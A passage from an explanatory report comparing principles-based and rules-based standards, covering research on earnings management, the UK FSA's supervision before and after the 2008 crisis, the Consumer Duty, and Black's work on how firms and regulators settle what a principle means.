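The study supports the idea that precise standards shift earnings management towards structuring, but it cannot show whether they reduce the total, because its sample consists of attempts and so omits any managers whom a precise standard deterred from trying. The auditors may also have forgotten or never noticed some attempts, and the sample covers one firm before PCAOB inspections began.

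### Experiments with accountants and finance executives

In an experiment, researchers can change the wording of a standard and keep everything else the same. *The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting* (Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1995) reports two such experiments with tax practitioners, comparing a vague verbal threshold for disclosing a tax position with a stricter numerical one.

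Under the verbal threshold, practitioners interpreted the words loosely to support an aggressive position. Under the numerical threshold, they instead judged the supporting evidence more generously. For example, someone who had read "a realistic chance" of winning in court as 20 per cent might, under a threshold of one in three, decide that the chance was 35 per cent. This shift left reporting as aggressive as before, even though the numerical threshold was stricter. These practitioners were deciding tax positions on behalf of clients, not preparing company accounts, but an accountant choosing a discount rate for a lease close to the 90 per cent threshold has much the same opportunity to adjust a judgement to get the desired result.

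Vague wording did not restrain auditors in an experiment by Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996). The correct accounting method depended on whether the company could "reasonably estimate" an amount. For some auditors, deciding that it could would justify the aggressive method, and for others it would justify the conservative one. Hackenbrack and Nelson also varied the risk that the client posed to the audit firm. Auditors allowed the aggressive method at moderate risk and required the conservative one at high risk, and in both cases they interpreted "reasonably estimate" in whichever way supported their choice.

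*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two later experiments which found that less precise standards can make managers more careful. Chief financial officers decided how to classify a lease using either a more or a less precise standard, and the strength of the company's audit committee also varied.

The executives were less likely to report aggressively under the less precise standard. They also agreed with one another more, contrary to what supporters of bright-line rules would expect. A strong audit committee made them less aggressive under the precise standard but made no difference under the less precise one. This is probably because a manager with no percentage to cite has to defend the treatment as a fair description of the deal.

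The executives' agreement is some evidence that compliance with principles can be checked, but it concerns one kind of decision with only two possible answers. Executives who agree that a lease is in substance a purchase might still choose very different growth rates when testing goodwill for impairment. The decision was also hypothetical, with no bonus, loan agreement or job at stake.

Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, gave experienced financial managers an incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet. They varied whether the standard was based on principles or rules, and whether the managers' auditor focused on principles, rules or what the client wanted. Moving from rules to principles made the managers less aggressive only when the auditor was principles-oriented. With a rules-oriented auditor it made no difference,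 presumably because the managers expected an argument about wording. The managers worked from descriptions of auditors, not real ones, so the experiment shows how they responded to the auditor they expected.

This helps explain why Agoglia and his co-authors found less aggressive reporting under the vaguer standard, while Hackenbrack and Nelson found that auditors interpreted a vague standard in whatever way suited them. Finance executives will apply a principle carefully if they expect a demanding reader, but if the reader has reasons to please the client, both can use the principle to justify the reporting they prefer. A newer experiment, *How do auditors' use of industry norms differentially impact management evaluations* (Boyle, 2024), starts from the related point that dealings with client managers influence how auditors behave, but it measures managers' opinions of audit quality rather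 than their reporting.

### Real leases and real lawsuits

Outside the laboratory, changing the wording of the lease standard seems to have had little effect. *The standard-setters' toolkit* examines leases around the time when Australia and the UK replaced their own standards with international ones, and one test also covers Canada's switch. Neither leaving out bright-line tests nor explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle materially increased the number of leases companies put on their balance sheets.

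That is hard to reconcile with the Agoglia experiments. This is probably because the chief financial officers in the experiments had only the text in front of them, while companies and auditors in Australia and the UK could draw on old habits, existing contracts and, as Benston and colleagues observed, the American percentages. Archival results, unlike experimental ones, can also reflect other changes that happened at the same time. Countries changed many other standards, and companies may have altered the kinds of leases they signed.

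Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2012) tested one reason why managers and auditors like precise rules, which is that following them could protect a company from lawsuits. In *Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation*, they scored US standards for features such as bright lines, exceptions and volume of guidance. They then examined whether violations of the more rules-based standards led to more or fewer securities class actions, in which shareholders sue together over misleading information. Detailed rules could also increase lawsuits by giving the shareholders' lawyers a clear breach to cite.

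They found fewer lawsuits over the more rules-based standards, but no link between the type of standard and the outcome of shareholder suits. The first result supports the auditors who described rules as protection. The second suggests that rules protect mainly by influencing which cases lawyers bring. However, lawyers consider many other factors, such as how far the share price fell, and violations of different standards differ in seriousness. Lawsuits also measure the risk that managers face, not how much they manipulate earnings.

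Folsom and colleagues (2017), in *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes*, combined scores for how rules-based each US standard was with estimates of how much each company relied on that standard. Companies that relied more on principles-based standards reported profits that were more informative to investors, which suggests that managers used at least some of their discretion to describe their businesses better.

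An average of this kind can hide a good deal of manipulation by some managers. Companies in different businesses, such as software and banking, also rely on different standards, and statistical controls may not capture all the other differences between them. All the companies were subject to the SEC, shareholder lawsuits and, for much of the period, PCAOB inspections, so the result may not apply in a country with weaker enforcement.

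### From accruals to real cuts after Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed enforcement much more than the wording of accounting standards. Chief executives had to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for knowingly false certification, and the PCAOB began inspecting auditors. If the 2005 model is right, managers should have biased their accounts less after the Act and cut more real spending.

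In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied the accounts of US companies from 1987 to 2005. They treated the part of each company's accruals that its circumstances could not explain as a sign of manipulation. Accrual-based earnings management rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and then fell, while real earnings management fell before the Act and rose after it. After the Act, companies that only just met important profit targets also used less accrual-based and more real earnings management than similar companies had before it.

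To measure real earnings management, researchers build on Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (2006). He compared companies that had narrowly avoided reporting a loss with others. Those that had narrowly avoided a loss had unusually low spending on things like research and advertising, and showed signs of offering discounts to bring sales forward. They also had unusually high production, which spreads fixed costs over more units and makes each sale look more profitable.

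Each of these measures depends on an estimate of what a normal company would have done. A company that cuts advertising because its product has failed can look the same as one that cuts it to reach a target. Yazdifar, Hesarzadeh and colleagues, in *Methodological Issues in Real Earnings Management*, reviewed studies from 2008 to 2020 and argued for a more consistent way of measuring real manipulation. The study by Cohen and his co-authors has another weakness. The Act applied to almost all listed US companies at once and followed a series of scandals and a stock market fall, so some managers may have stopped stretching accruals because investors and journalists were suddenly paying attention, rather than because of the Act.

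According to HKUST, Amy Zang found that managers choose between real changes, such as cutting research, and adjustments to accounting estimates according to the drawbacks of each. A suspect company that does little of one is likely to do more of the other. Managers must make real changes during the year, but they can adjust estimates afterwards, when they know how far they are from the target. This timing makes substitution practical, but a manager who cut too little research in November, and whose auditor will not accept a lower repair estimate in January, may miss the target.

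### Standards or enforcement

Shares became more liquid, meaning cheaper and easier to trade, in many countries after they adopted IFRS, and supporters of the standards took this as evidence that IFRS had improved reporting. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) questioned that interpretation in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*. They studied liquidity using differences in when countries and companies made the change.

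IFRS by itself had little effect. The gains were concentrated in five European countries that strengthened enforcement of financial reporting at about the same time, for example by having a regulator review company accounts proactively. Countries that adopted IFRS without strengthening enforcement showed little improvement, even when their legal systems were already strong. Companies that faced the tougher enforcement without switching standards at that time had gains similar to companies that switched.

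Christensen and his co-authors acknowledged that other changes in those five countries could have contributed. Liquidity depends on much more than the honesty of accounts, so the study does not measure earnings management directly. But it weakens the claim that a change of standards explains what happened in markets afterwards.

Germany provides a more direct test because many companies there chose IFRS in the years before it became compulsory in 2005, while German enforcement was weak. *Earnings management under German GAAP versus IFRS* (Van Tendeloo and Vanstraelen, 2005) compared these companies with those that kept to German rules and found that the IFRS users did not manage earnings any less. Companies that volunteer may differ from the rest, for instance because they want foreign investors, but that should have made them appear to manage earnings less.

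Stronger enforcement also has drawbacks. Wagenhofer cites studies from 2020 in which proactive enforcement raised audit fees, made accruals more conservative and reduced the value of companies. In *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality*, Ewert and Wagenhofer model an auditor, a manager and a public enforcer, and show that reporting quality can fall if enforcement is too strong. The auditor corrects both honest errors and manipulation, while the enforcer looks for manipulation afterwards. If the enforcer's presence leads the auditor to do less work, more honest errors remain. In the published version, as Wagenhofer summarises it, stronger enforcement always reduces earnings management and usually improves reporting quality, with an exception where companies' internal controls are inefficient.

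### Which method, and who was checking

The studies disagree less when compared by the kind of earnings management they could detect and the people who stood in its way.

| Study | What it could detect | Who was checking |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Biased estimates and structuring that auditors noticed | Auditors before PCAOB inspections |
| Cuccia and co-authors | Generous readings of words or evidence | Nobody directly |
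| Agoglia and co-authors | Aggressive lease classification | A strong or weak audit committee |
| Jamal and Tan | Aggressive lease classification | Auditors with different outlooks |
| Cohen and co-authors | Biased estimates and real cuts | US regulators with new powers |
| Christensen and co-authors | Neither, only ease of trading | National regulators, some of them newly strengthened |

A precise standard can stop a manager from choosing a convenient figure if it fixes that figure, as a prescribed discount rate would. If it leaves any input open, the Cuccia experiments suggest that the bias moves to that input, and the auditors' survey suggests that managers then design transactions to fit the standard. An auditor cannot easily prove that either response breaches the standard.

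A principle makes structuring deals harder to defend, but only if someone is willing to ask what a deal is for. In Jamal and Tan's study, managers changed their behaviour when they expected an auditor who would ask. The German companies that chose IFRS faced little enforcement and reported much as before.

Strong enforcement works mainly against biased estimates, and the rise in cuts to real spending after Sarbanes-Oxley is the best evidence that some managers turn to methods the enforcer cannot act against. That rise is not evidence against precision itself, because the Act left most of the standards' wording unchanged. To isolate the effect of precision, a researcher would need a standard whose wording changed while enforcement stayed the same, along with good measures of estimates, structuring and real spending in the same companies. The lease study of Australia and the UK comes close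 to meeting the first condition, but it covers only how companies classified leases.

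## The UK Financial Services Authority's principles-based regime and the 2008 crisis

After the banking crisis of 2007 and 2008, the FSA supervised large banks very differently but kept its eleven Principles for Businesses. This is roughly the reverse of the test that accounting researchers lack, in which the wording of standards would change while enforcement stayed the same. The UK case helps to separate the effect of the principles from the effect of the people applying them, although much else changed in those years.

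### The Principles and the rules beside them

Most of the Principles are one sentence long. Principle 1 reads "A firm must conduct its business with integrity", and Principle 4 reads "A firm must maintain adequate financial resources". Principle 6 requires firms to pay due regard to their customers' interests and treat them fairly. Principle 11 requires them to be open with regulators and to disclose anything the FSA would reasonably expect to know. Principle 11 is the most useful of the eleven for checking compliance, because it obliges a firm to report bad news even when the regulator has not asked for it.

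The FSA kept several thousand pages of detailed rules under its principles-based regime, as Black (2010) points out in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*. European law required many of them, so the FSA could cut rules only in some areas. It reduced its money laundering rules to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry group, but the old rules had mostly repeated that guidance or the law.

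In 2007 the FSA announced that it would rely more on principles and judge firms by outcomes. According to Black, it had four reasons. Detailed rules had failed to prevent scandals such as the mis-selling of financial products to the public. Requirements about outcomes would last longer in a changing market. Senior managers and small firms could understand principles more easily than a mass of rules. Finally, having so many rules encouraged firms to follow their letter and ignore their purpose.

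The regime also had a commercial motive. London was competing with New York for international financial business, and politicians advertised the British approach as "light touch".

### Treating Customers Fairly

The FSA's main example of its approach was Treating Customers Fairly, a programme for firms that dealt with the public, which it based on Principle 6. In 2006 it set six outcomes. One was the outcome about corporate culture that Black and her co-authors thought hard to measure. The other five were, in short:

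- firms design products for particular groups of customers and sell them to those groups;
- customers get clear information before, during and after a sale;
- any advice suits the customer's circumstances;
- products and service turn out as firms have led customers to expect;
- customers face no unreasonable barriers if they want to switch, claim or complain.

Firms had until the end of March 2008 to put in place management information, figures and records that would show whether they were treating customers fairly. By the end of December 2008, they had to be able to demonstrate that they did so consistently.

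Firms had to produce this evidence for every stage of a product's life, including its design, its marketing and the commission paid to sales staff. They also had to test their own sales teams with mystery shoppers, people who pose as customers. Some firms offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that their products were suitable. The FSA replied that customers often cannot judge a complicated product and may be happy with an unsuitable one. Satisfaction scores are easy to collect and check, but they do not measure suitability.

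### One lender under supervision

The FSA used a risk assessment system called ARROW to decide how closely to watch each firm. Suppose a mortgage lender has 200,000 borrowers. The FSA rates its impact, which is how much harm its failure or misconduct would do, and how likely that harm is. Before visiting, supervisors ask for board papers, the business plan, complaints figures and mystery shopping results. They then interview the directors and the heads of lending, risk and compliance.

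The complaints figures show that many of a lender's borrowers have trouble moving to a competitor. The supervisors ask for a sample of its files and find that it answers new customers in two days and departing customers in six weeks. No rule sets a time limit, but the supervisors conclude that six weeks is an unreasonable barrier and so a failure to treat customers fairly.

A panel of FSA managers reviews the findings, decides when the next full assessment will take place, and approves a risk mitigation programme, which is a list of actions. Here the programme requires the lender to cut the delay to two weeks by June and to send monthly figures. Until the next assessment, the supervisors hold "close and continuous" meetings with the lender, follow up on the programme and update their view of the lender's risks. If the delay persists, the FSA can require a report from an outside expert at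 the lender's expense or open an enforcement case. Anyone can check whether the lender met the two-week target, but the decision that six weeks was unfair depends on the supervisors' judgment.

### What the auditors found at Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank in the north-east of England that grew quickly by borrowing from financial markets, while most of its rivals relied more on savers' deposits. In August 2007 those markets largely stopped lending. On 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had received emergency support from the Bank of England, and by the next day customers were queuing to withdraw their money. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, this was the first run on a UK bank since Victorian times. The committee mainly blamed the directors, whose business model it called reckless, but it also concluded that the FSA had "systematically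 failed in its regulatory duty".

The FSA asked its internal auditors to review its supervision of the bank between January 2005 and August 2007, and published a summary in March 2008. Two news reports from that week, Moore (2008), *The blame game*, and Pollock (2008), *FSA's many failings*, give the main findings, which show failures at each stage the invented lender went through.

Northern Rock's last full assessment was in February 2006. Its supervisors proposed another after two years, but FSA managers extended the gap to three. The panel's papers did not have to contain developed financial analysis, so the panel could not see how much the bank's funding differed from that of its rivals. The auditors could not fully reconstruct the decision, because staff had not kept formal records of key meetings. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme.

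Supervisors held eight close and continuous meetings with the bank in the whole period, with none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Two of the seven were telephone calls. The other five took place on a single day, and the auditors found agendas for them but only one partial typed record. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings each, apparently in the same months of 2007 alone.

The FSA also staffed its supervision of Northern Rock oddly. Until June 2006, a department that mainly supervised insurance companies oversaw the bank. The bank then moved to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group, and in February 2007 it was grouped with other deposit-taking banks. Three heads of department were responsible for it in a little over two and a half years. The department that supervised the big banks had lost 20 staff in four years despite a growing workload.

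The team did not seem to understand that close and continuous supervision included regularly reassessing the bank's risks, and it recorded none of the new risks of 2006 and 2007 in the FSA's database. As a result, according to Black, the FSA as a whole assumed far more monitoring was taking place than was the case.

The FSA insisted that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves To Enhance Supervision* reproduces its press release, in which the FSA's board reaffirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation". The board had an obvious interest in blaming the failure on poor execution. But the auditors had found breaches of the FSA's own fairly specific procedures, and nothing in the published findings suggests a dispute over what a Principle meant.

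### Principles as the cause

After the crisis, many politicians and commentators blamed principles-based regulation itself, which they thought had trusted banks to behave responsibly. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, seemed to concede part of this when he said in a March 2009 speech that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

Principle 4 required firms to maintain "adequate financial resources". A bank that cannot repay its debts when markets close arguably lacks them, so the Principles already covered Northern Rock's weakness. According to Black, supervisors did not apply them because the FSA's risk assessments measured threats to its legal objectives and made little use of either the Principles or the detailed rules. Different parts of the organisation had designed the risk assessment system and the rulebook at about the same time.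 Staff turned to the Principles mainly when they were considering enforcement, after something had gone wrong.

The Treating Customers Fairly initiative is stronger evidence against blaming principles. It rested almost entirely on one Principle, and the FSA supervised it intrusively in the same years that it neglected Northern Rock. Black suggests that the FSA may not have been principles-based enough, since it never applied the principles-based approach to the financial soundness of banks.

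Ford (2010), in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, argues that the crisis does not discredit principles-based regulation. In her view, it works when regulators have enough staff, information, expertise and independence to challenge the industry's interpretation of the principles. Without that challenge, firms end up regulating themselves.

Ford and Black are both sympathetic to principles-based regulation. Ford set out to restate the case for it, and Black had earlier co-written a guide to making it work. Their defence also risks becoming impossible to refute, because any failure can be blamed on applying the principles badly. If principles need a confident and well-staffed regulator, and governments tend not to provide one during a boom, that dependence is a practical weakness of the method.

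In a 2007 article, published before the crisis, the American law professor Lawrence Cunningham proposed retiring the rhetoric of "principles-based systems" in corporate law, securities regulation and accounting. According to Black, he thought the rivalry between London and New York had distorted the argument, and that people should abandon it and return to fundamentals. The FSA's history supports him to the extent that the "principles-based" label covered broadly worded requirements, a trusting style of supervision and a sales pitch for London, which did not have to go together. Securities regulators in British Columbia, for example, adopted the supervisory style although they could not rewrite their detailed law.

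### Thin supervision and pressure for a light touch

The audit strongly supports the explanation that the FSA was not supervising enough, at least for Northern Rock. That explanation is less convincing for the later failures of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and HBOS, two much bigger banks that needed government rescues in 2008. In evidence to the inquiry behind the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009), RBS's former chairman described the FSA's supervision of the bank as "close and continuous". Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, said it had supervised HBOS competently but according to a mistaken philosophy.

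Turner also told the committee that the FSA had faced political pressure. He said speeches from both sides of the House of Commons had urged it to regulate more lightly, and that people would have accused it of blocking home ownership if it had restrained mortgage lending in 2004. The contrast with Treating Customers Fairly fits this account. Banks could threaten to take international business elsewhere, whereas high-street customers were not going to move abroad and could vote.

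The committee found Turner's account plausible but did not accept it as an excuse, because the FSA was legally independent and did not need permission to regulate banks properly. Turner's evidence also spread the blame, though he had little personal reason to defend decisions made before he arrived.

### Mistaken beliefs that detailed rules shared

In the FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009), written at the request of the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Turner placed the failure in a much wider context. He identified three causes, which The Global Treasurer's *The FSA Publishes the Turner Review* (2009) summarises as imbalances in the world economy, financial innovation of little social value, and serious deficiencies in the rules on bank capital and liquidity. An exaggerated faith in rational and self-correcting markets lay behind them. The FSA had checked whether a bank had suitable committees,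 reporting lines and procedures, and left business strategy to its managers.

This explanation matters for the comparison of rules and principles because the capital rules, which an international committee of regulators had agreed in Basel, were extremely detailed. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The rules required a bank to multiply each loan by a risk weight and hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of the total. Under the second version, Basel II, large banks could estimate the weights with their own models.

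Suppose a bank holds £100bn of mortgages and its model supports a weight of 15 per cent. The weighted total is £15bn, so the bank needs £1.2bn of capital, and losses of 1.2 per cent on its mortgages would use it all up. As with the old lease tests, a supervisor could check the arithmetic exactly, but the result depended on an estimate that house prices would not fall steeply. In June 2007 the FSA allowed Northern Rock to use its own models, which reduced the capital it needed, and in July the bank announced a 30 per cent increase in its dividend. It was also running short of cash, which was a more pressing problem than its capital.

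Market prices were not a useful warning either. Turner told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the cost of insuring against bank defaults fell to around its lowest level ever in June 2007, weeks before the markets froze. The committee thought the Basel rules had failed to prevent the crisis and had arguably made it worse by distracting leading experts.

Mistaken beliefs about risk probably best explain the wider banking crisis, since they affected closely supervised banks and the most detailed rules as well as the FSA's approach. Thin supervision better explains why nobody at the FSA challenged Northern Rock. House of Commons Treasury Committee witnesses also identified a disadvantage of relying on judgment that is unrelated to bad drafting. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, said that if the FSA had told banks before 2007 that they were taking too much risk, they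 would have pointed to ten years of profits and asked for proof that it would end badly, which the FSA could not have given.

With a numerical limit, the supervisor avoids that argument. *The Turner Review* proposed a maximum leverage ratio, which caps a bank's total assets relative to its capital and ignores risk weights. If the limit required capital of 3 per cent of assets, the invented bank would need £3bn instead of £1.2bn, whatever its model showed. The committee supported the proposal and wanted extra capital requirements in booms to follow simple rules as far as possible. Ford, though a supporter of principles, also thought bright lines might suit capital requirements. Banks can get around a leverage limit too, for instance by moving assets off the balance sheet or choosing riskier ones. This is one reason Turner proposed it as a backstop to the other rules.

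### Intensive supervision

The FSA now turned to what Sants called the intensive supervisory model. *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants* reports that he said the FSA would judge firms on the consequences of their actions, not on compliance with any individual rule. The FSA still focused on outcomes but trusted managers much less. According to Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009), Sants planned to hire 280 extra supervisors and specialists by the end of 2009, increasing supervisory capacity by 30 per cent.

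Supervisors began to question banks' business models, accounting judgments and access to cash. The former chairman of Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage bank, described many periods of daily reporting to the FSA after Northern Rock's collapse. The bank still failed in September 2008, so close supervision may not be enough if it starts late.

Sants described the change as a move from observable facts to "judgments about the future". That made supervision more relevant to the risks but harder to check from outside. An outsider can tell from a bank's records whether it has a risk committee, but not whether its lending will go wrong in three years. Andrew Lilico, an economist, warned the House of Commons Treasury Committee of "regulatory badging", in which investors stop examining a bank because they assume the regulator has done so. Turner thought this possible in theory but unlikely in practice.

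### Making named managers responsible

The FSA's approval of senior staff had been another formality. Firms needed its permission to appoint people to certain roles, and between December 2001 and the committee's inquiry it received about 51,700 applications. It investigated 616 in detail and refused four, and applicants withdrew another 75. It looked mainly for signs of dishonesty and left firms to judge competence. Once it began interviewing candidates for the most influential positions, it rejected 25 people after 332 interviews between October 2008 and January 2010, according to Black.

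In 2013, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over conduct regulation, and the new Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, began to supervise the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Senior Managers Regime began to apply to banks in March 2016, and the FCA extended it to most other financial firms in December 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm breaches a requirement, the regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area, provided they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The law originally required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect.

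The Senior Managers and Certification Regime combines rules and principles. Anyone with access to a manager's statement of responsibilities can see whether that person was responsible for, say, mortgage lending, so managers can no longer use the excuse that a decision belonged to a committee. Deciding whether a manager took reasonable steps still requires judgment. In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed simplifying the regime, mainly to reduce paperwork.

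### The Consumer Duty

The biggest recent addition is another broad principle, Principle 12, which since July 2023 has required firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The FCA calls this the Consumer Duty, and in July 2024 extended it to products that firms no longer sell. Where it applies, it replaces Principles 6 and 7, the older requirements on fair treatment and clear communication.

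Three general rules support it, requiring firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed requirements cover product design, price and value, customers' understanding, and the support they receive. Price is the largest change from Treating Customers Fairly. A firm selling a savings account or an insurance policy must assess whether the price is reasonable relative to the benefits, not just whether it described the product honestly. Firms must monitor the results their customers get, and their boards must review a report on this at least once a year.

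The FCA can demand the data behind such a report, so evidence is easier to get than for most broad promises. Agreeing on a verdict is harder, because two competent reviewers could disagree about whether an insurance policy that pays out 50p in claims for each £1 of premiums offers fair value. Researchers will also struggle to measure the Duty's effect, because it began to apply to most retail firms on the same day, when interest rates were rising quickly.

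In 2024 the FCA began to ask which detailed rules the Duty had made unnecessary. In July 2025 it removed a rule that required many conversations between mortgage lenders and customers to lead to formal advice. In December 2025 it dropped the requirement for insurers to review each product at least every 12 months, and let them choose an interval that suits the risk of harm. It also removed the minimum of 15 hours' training a year for insurance staff. The FCA applied similar reasoning to contactless card payments, and since March 2026 payment firms with strong fraud controls have been able to set their own limit in place of the fixed £100.

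Each of these changes removes a requirement that was easy to check. An inspector could once find a missed product review by comparing two dates. Now the inspector has to judge whether a gap of, say, 20 months was reasonable for a simple travel policy, which requires the firm's claims and complaints data. The old rule treated that policy the same as a complex one that was harming customers, so the FCA may get better reviews where they matter if it has enough staff to make these judgements.

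## How firms and supervisors settle what a principle means

A travel insurer that wants to wait 20 months between reviews of a simple policy cannot tell from the FCA's wording whether that is reasonable. It will probably ask its supervisor or trade association and look at what other insurers do. In practice, "reasonable" then means the answer they reach, at least for the people who took part.

In *Regulatory Conversations*, Black (2002) uses the title phrase for the communication between everyone involved in regulating an activity. She examines five claims from discourse analysis, the study of how people use language in social settings. The first is that the meaning of words varies with context, and groups have to coordinate to develop a common usage. Second, the way people talk affects how they see themselves, and so how they act. Third, language frames what they think and count as knowledge.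 Fourth, it carries the values of particular groups, often powerful ones. Fifth, people can always contest a meaning.

People who all understand the word "fairly" may apply it differently. A marketing manager may think a bank treats customers fairly if they are satisfied and stay. A lawyer may check whether the bank kept to its contracts, and a supervisor may ask whether customers needed what they bought. They share a reading only when each can predict what the others would decide about a new case, and they usually get there by discussing a number of cases.

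Suppose the travel insurer tells its supervisor about its 20-month review interval. The supervisor asks for claims and complaints data, which show few problems with single-trip cover but many rejected medical claims on the annual policy. The supervisor accepts 20 months for the single-trip policy and asks for yearly reviews of the other. When the next insurer raises the question, the supervisor starts from that answer. After many such discussions, insurers and the supervisor know that rejected claims matter more than the age of a policy, although the regulation still requires only an interval that suits the risk of harm.

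Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, calls a group that shares a reading of a principle an interpretive community. Her example is AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. Each AIM company has to retain a nominated adviser, who guides it on rules that are often principles, such as having "appropriate" corporate governance. The rules did not specify how many shares a company had to make available to the public, but people in the market knew that the exchange expected at least 10 per cent.

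Anyone who knew about the 10 per cent could check it as easily as a speed limit, but someone with only the rulebook would not have known to look for it. An interpretive community can therefore make a principle checkable for its members but not for outsiders. The community also depends on newcomers learning the unwritten part. In 2007 the exchange restated its rules and wrote down some of what members had taken for granted.

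### Where the guidance comes from

A private answer helps only one firm, so regulators also explain principles to wider audiences. The table lists the FSA's main channels in rough order of formality.

| Channel | Who hears it | Does it bind the regulator? | Can an outsider check a firm against it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private supervisory meeting | The firm and its supervisors | No, though the firm will expect consistency | Only with access to a good record |
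| Speech | Anyone who follows the regulator | No | Rarely, because most speeches are general |
| Letter to chief executives | The firms concerned, and others if the regulator publishes it | No | Yes, if it asks for a specific step |
| Case studies of good and poor practice | Everyone | No | Partly, by comparison |
| Confirmed industry guidance | Firms in the industry and anyone who obtains a copy | Partly | It can show compliance but not a breach |
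| Published penalty | Everyone | Loosely, as a precedent | Yes, if the facts are similar and the notice gives enough of them |

The FSA stated that its guidance did not bind firms, but Black reported in her Sydney lecture that most firms treated it as binding. Compliance staff and lawyers studied each speech for hints of a change in approach and worried that they had missed something.

Confirmed industry guidance was the closest the FSA came to a safe harbour for the Principles, though it did not have that formal status. A trade association wrote the guidance and the FSA confirmed it. A firm could then use it as a "shield" against enforcement, but the FSA undertook not to use it as a "sword" against firms that did something else. If the guidance suggested settling simple claims within ten working days, a checker could conclude that a firm taking eight days was probably safe. For a firm taking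 15, the checker would have to go back to the Principle and ask whether 15 days was fair.

Firms that need more certainty than this need a detailed rule. Black argued that a principles-based regime should include some detailed rules as "fixed points", for instance where investors have to compare the charges on different products.

Published penalties may be a weaker guide to a Principle's meaning than they appear, because many come from settlements. The firm and the regulator both compromise to settle, so the published reasoning may reflect what they could agree on more than the best reading of the Principle.

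### From "fairly" to a spreadsheet

One of the six outcomes the FSA drew from Principle 6 was that customers should face no unreasonable barriers to making a claim. In 2007 the FSA added guidance on what produces a fair culture and on the information managers should collect. An insurer then had to find a way to measure the outcome. It might track the share of claims it settled within ten working days, with a target of 90 per cent and a red warning below 80.

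Anyone with the claims data can check whether the insurer met its 90 per cent target. But the insurer chose both the measure and the target, and neither covers claims that customers gave up on because the form was too long.

Gilad (2012), in *How Firms Translate Regulatory Messages*, studied this process at large financial companies. She interviewed 61 people between 2008 and 2010, most of them at insurers, banks and building societies, and analysed 16 FSA speeches. The speeches mentioned senior management 165 times and culture 97 times, but mis-selling, the problem behind the initiative, only 17 times. Gilad thinks the FSA was probably avoiding a subject on which firms were defensive.

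At first most firms did very little because they believed they already treated customers fairly, citing their satisfaction and retention figures. Two had started a formal programme by 2005 and four more started one in 2006, but 15 waited until 2007 or 2008, when the FSA had set deadlines and increased the pressure.

Gilad had detailed information on the changes at 16 firms. All of them produced management information, typically a spreadsheet arranged around the six outcomes, with targets and red, amber and green ratings. The FSA had wanted senior managers to use these figures to find and fix problems, but the firms mainly saw them as a way to show the FSA that their existing practices were fair. They mostly used data they already had, and set targets that typically matched or slightly exceeded their current performance. They also trained staff in the FSA's vocabulary, and some handed out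 mugs and mouse mats. One compliance officer correctly guessed from posters about fairness at a subsidiary that the FSA had just visited.

Some changes affected how firms operated. Eleven firms changed how they designed or reviewed products, and nine adjusted staff pay. However, they often did this by asking customers for more feedback or linking bonuses to satisfaction scores, despite the FSA's objections to such scores. No firm changed the structure of the commission it paid to independent distributors.

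In June 2008 the FSA reported that 87 per cent of large and medium-sized firms failed its review of their progress. It cancelled the final review that November to concentrate on the financial crisis, and published no later figures. Meanwhile, banks went on mis-selling payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if the borrower loses their income. According to Gilad, the mis-selling continued until the competition authority banned it.

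A checker could have confirmed that a firm had the spreadsheet, the training records and the targets while the firm was still selling policies to people who did not need them. Such a firm may still have been trying to comply. Gilad argues that even a firm committed to complying will interpret a requirement through ideas it already uses, and most of the ideas about customers had come from marketing. She chose Treating Customers Fairly as an extreme case of an ambiguous requirement, so firms may change the meaning of other principles less when they apply them. She also relied on what staff told her about their own firms.

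### Black's seven paradoxes

Black set out seven ways in which principles-based regulation can produce the opposite of what its supporters expect:

- **Interpretation:** people can give a general principle a very precise meaning in practice.
- **Communication:** plain wording helps managers understand a requirement, but it can confuse lawyers, and so can a flood of guidance.
- **Compliance:** firms have freedom to choose their methods, but uncertainty can make them cautious and alike.
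- **Enforcement:** principles need enforcement to be credible, but too much of it makes firms demand detailed rules.
- **Internal management:** compliance staff gain a bigger role, which can overload them if they were weak to begin with.
- **Ethics:** principles invite a firm to ask what is right, but also to calculate the risk of getting it wrong.
- **Trust:** principles can build trust between regulator and firm, but they work only if some trust already exists.

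Black thinks many of these problems can also occur under detailed rules, so they are not necessarily a reason to prefer rules. Three of them directly affect how far compliance can be checked.

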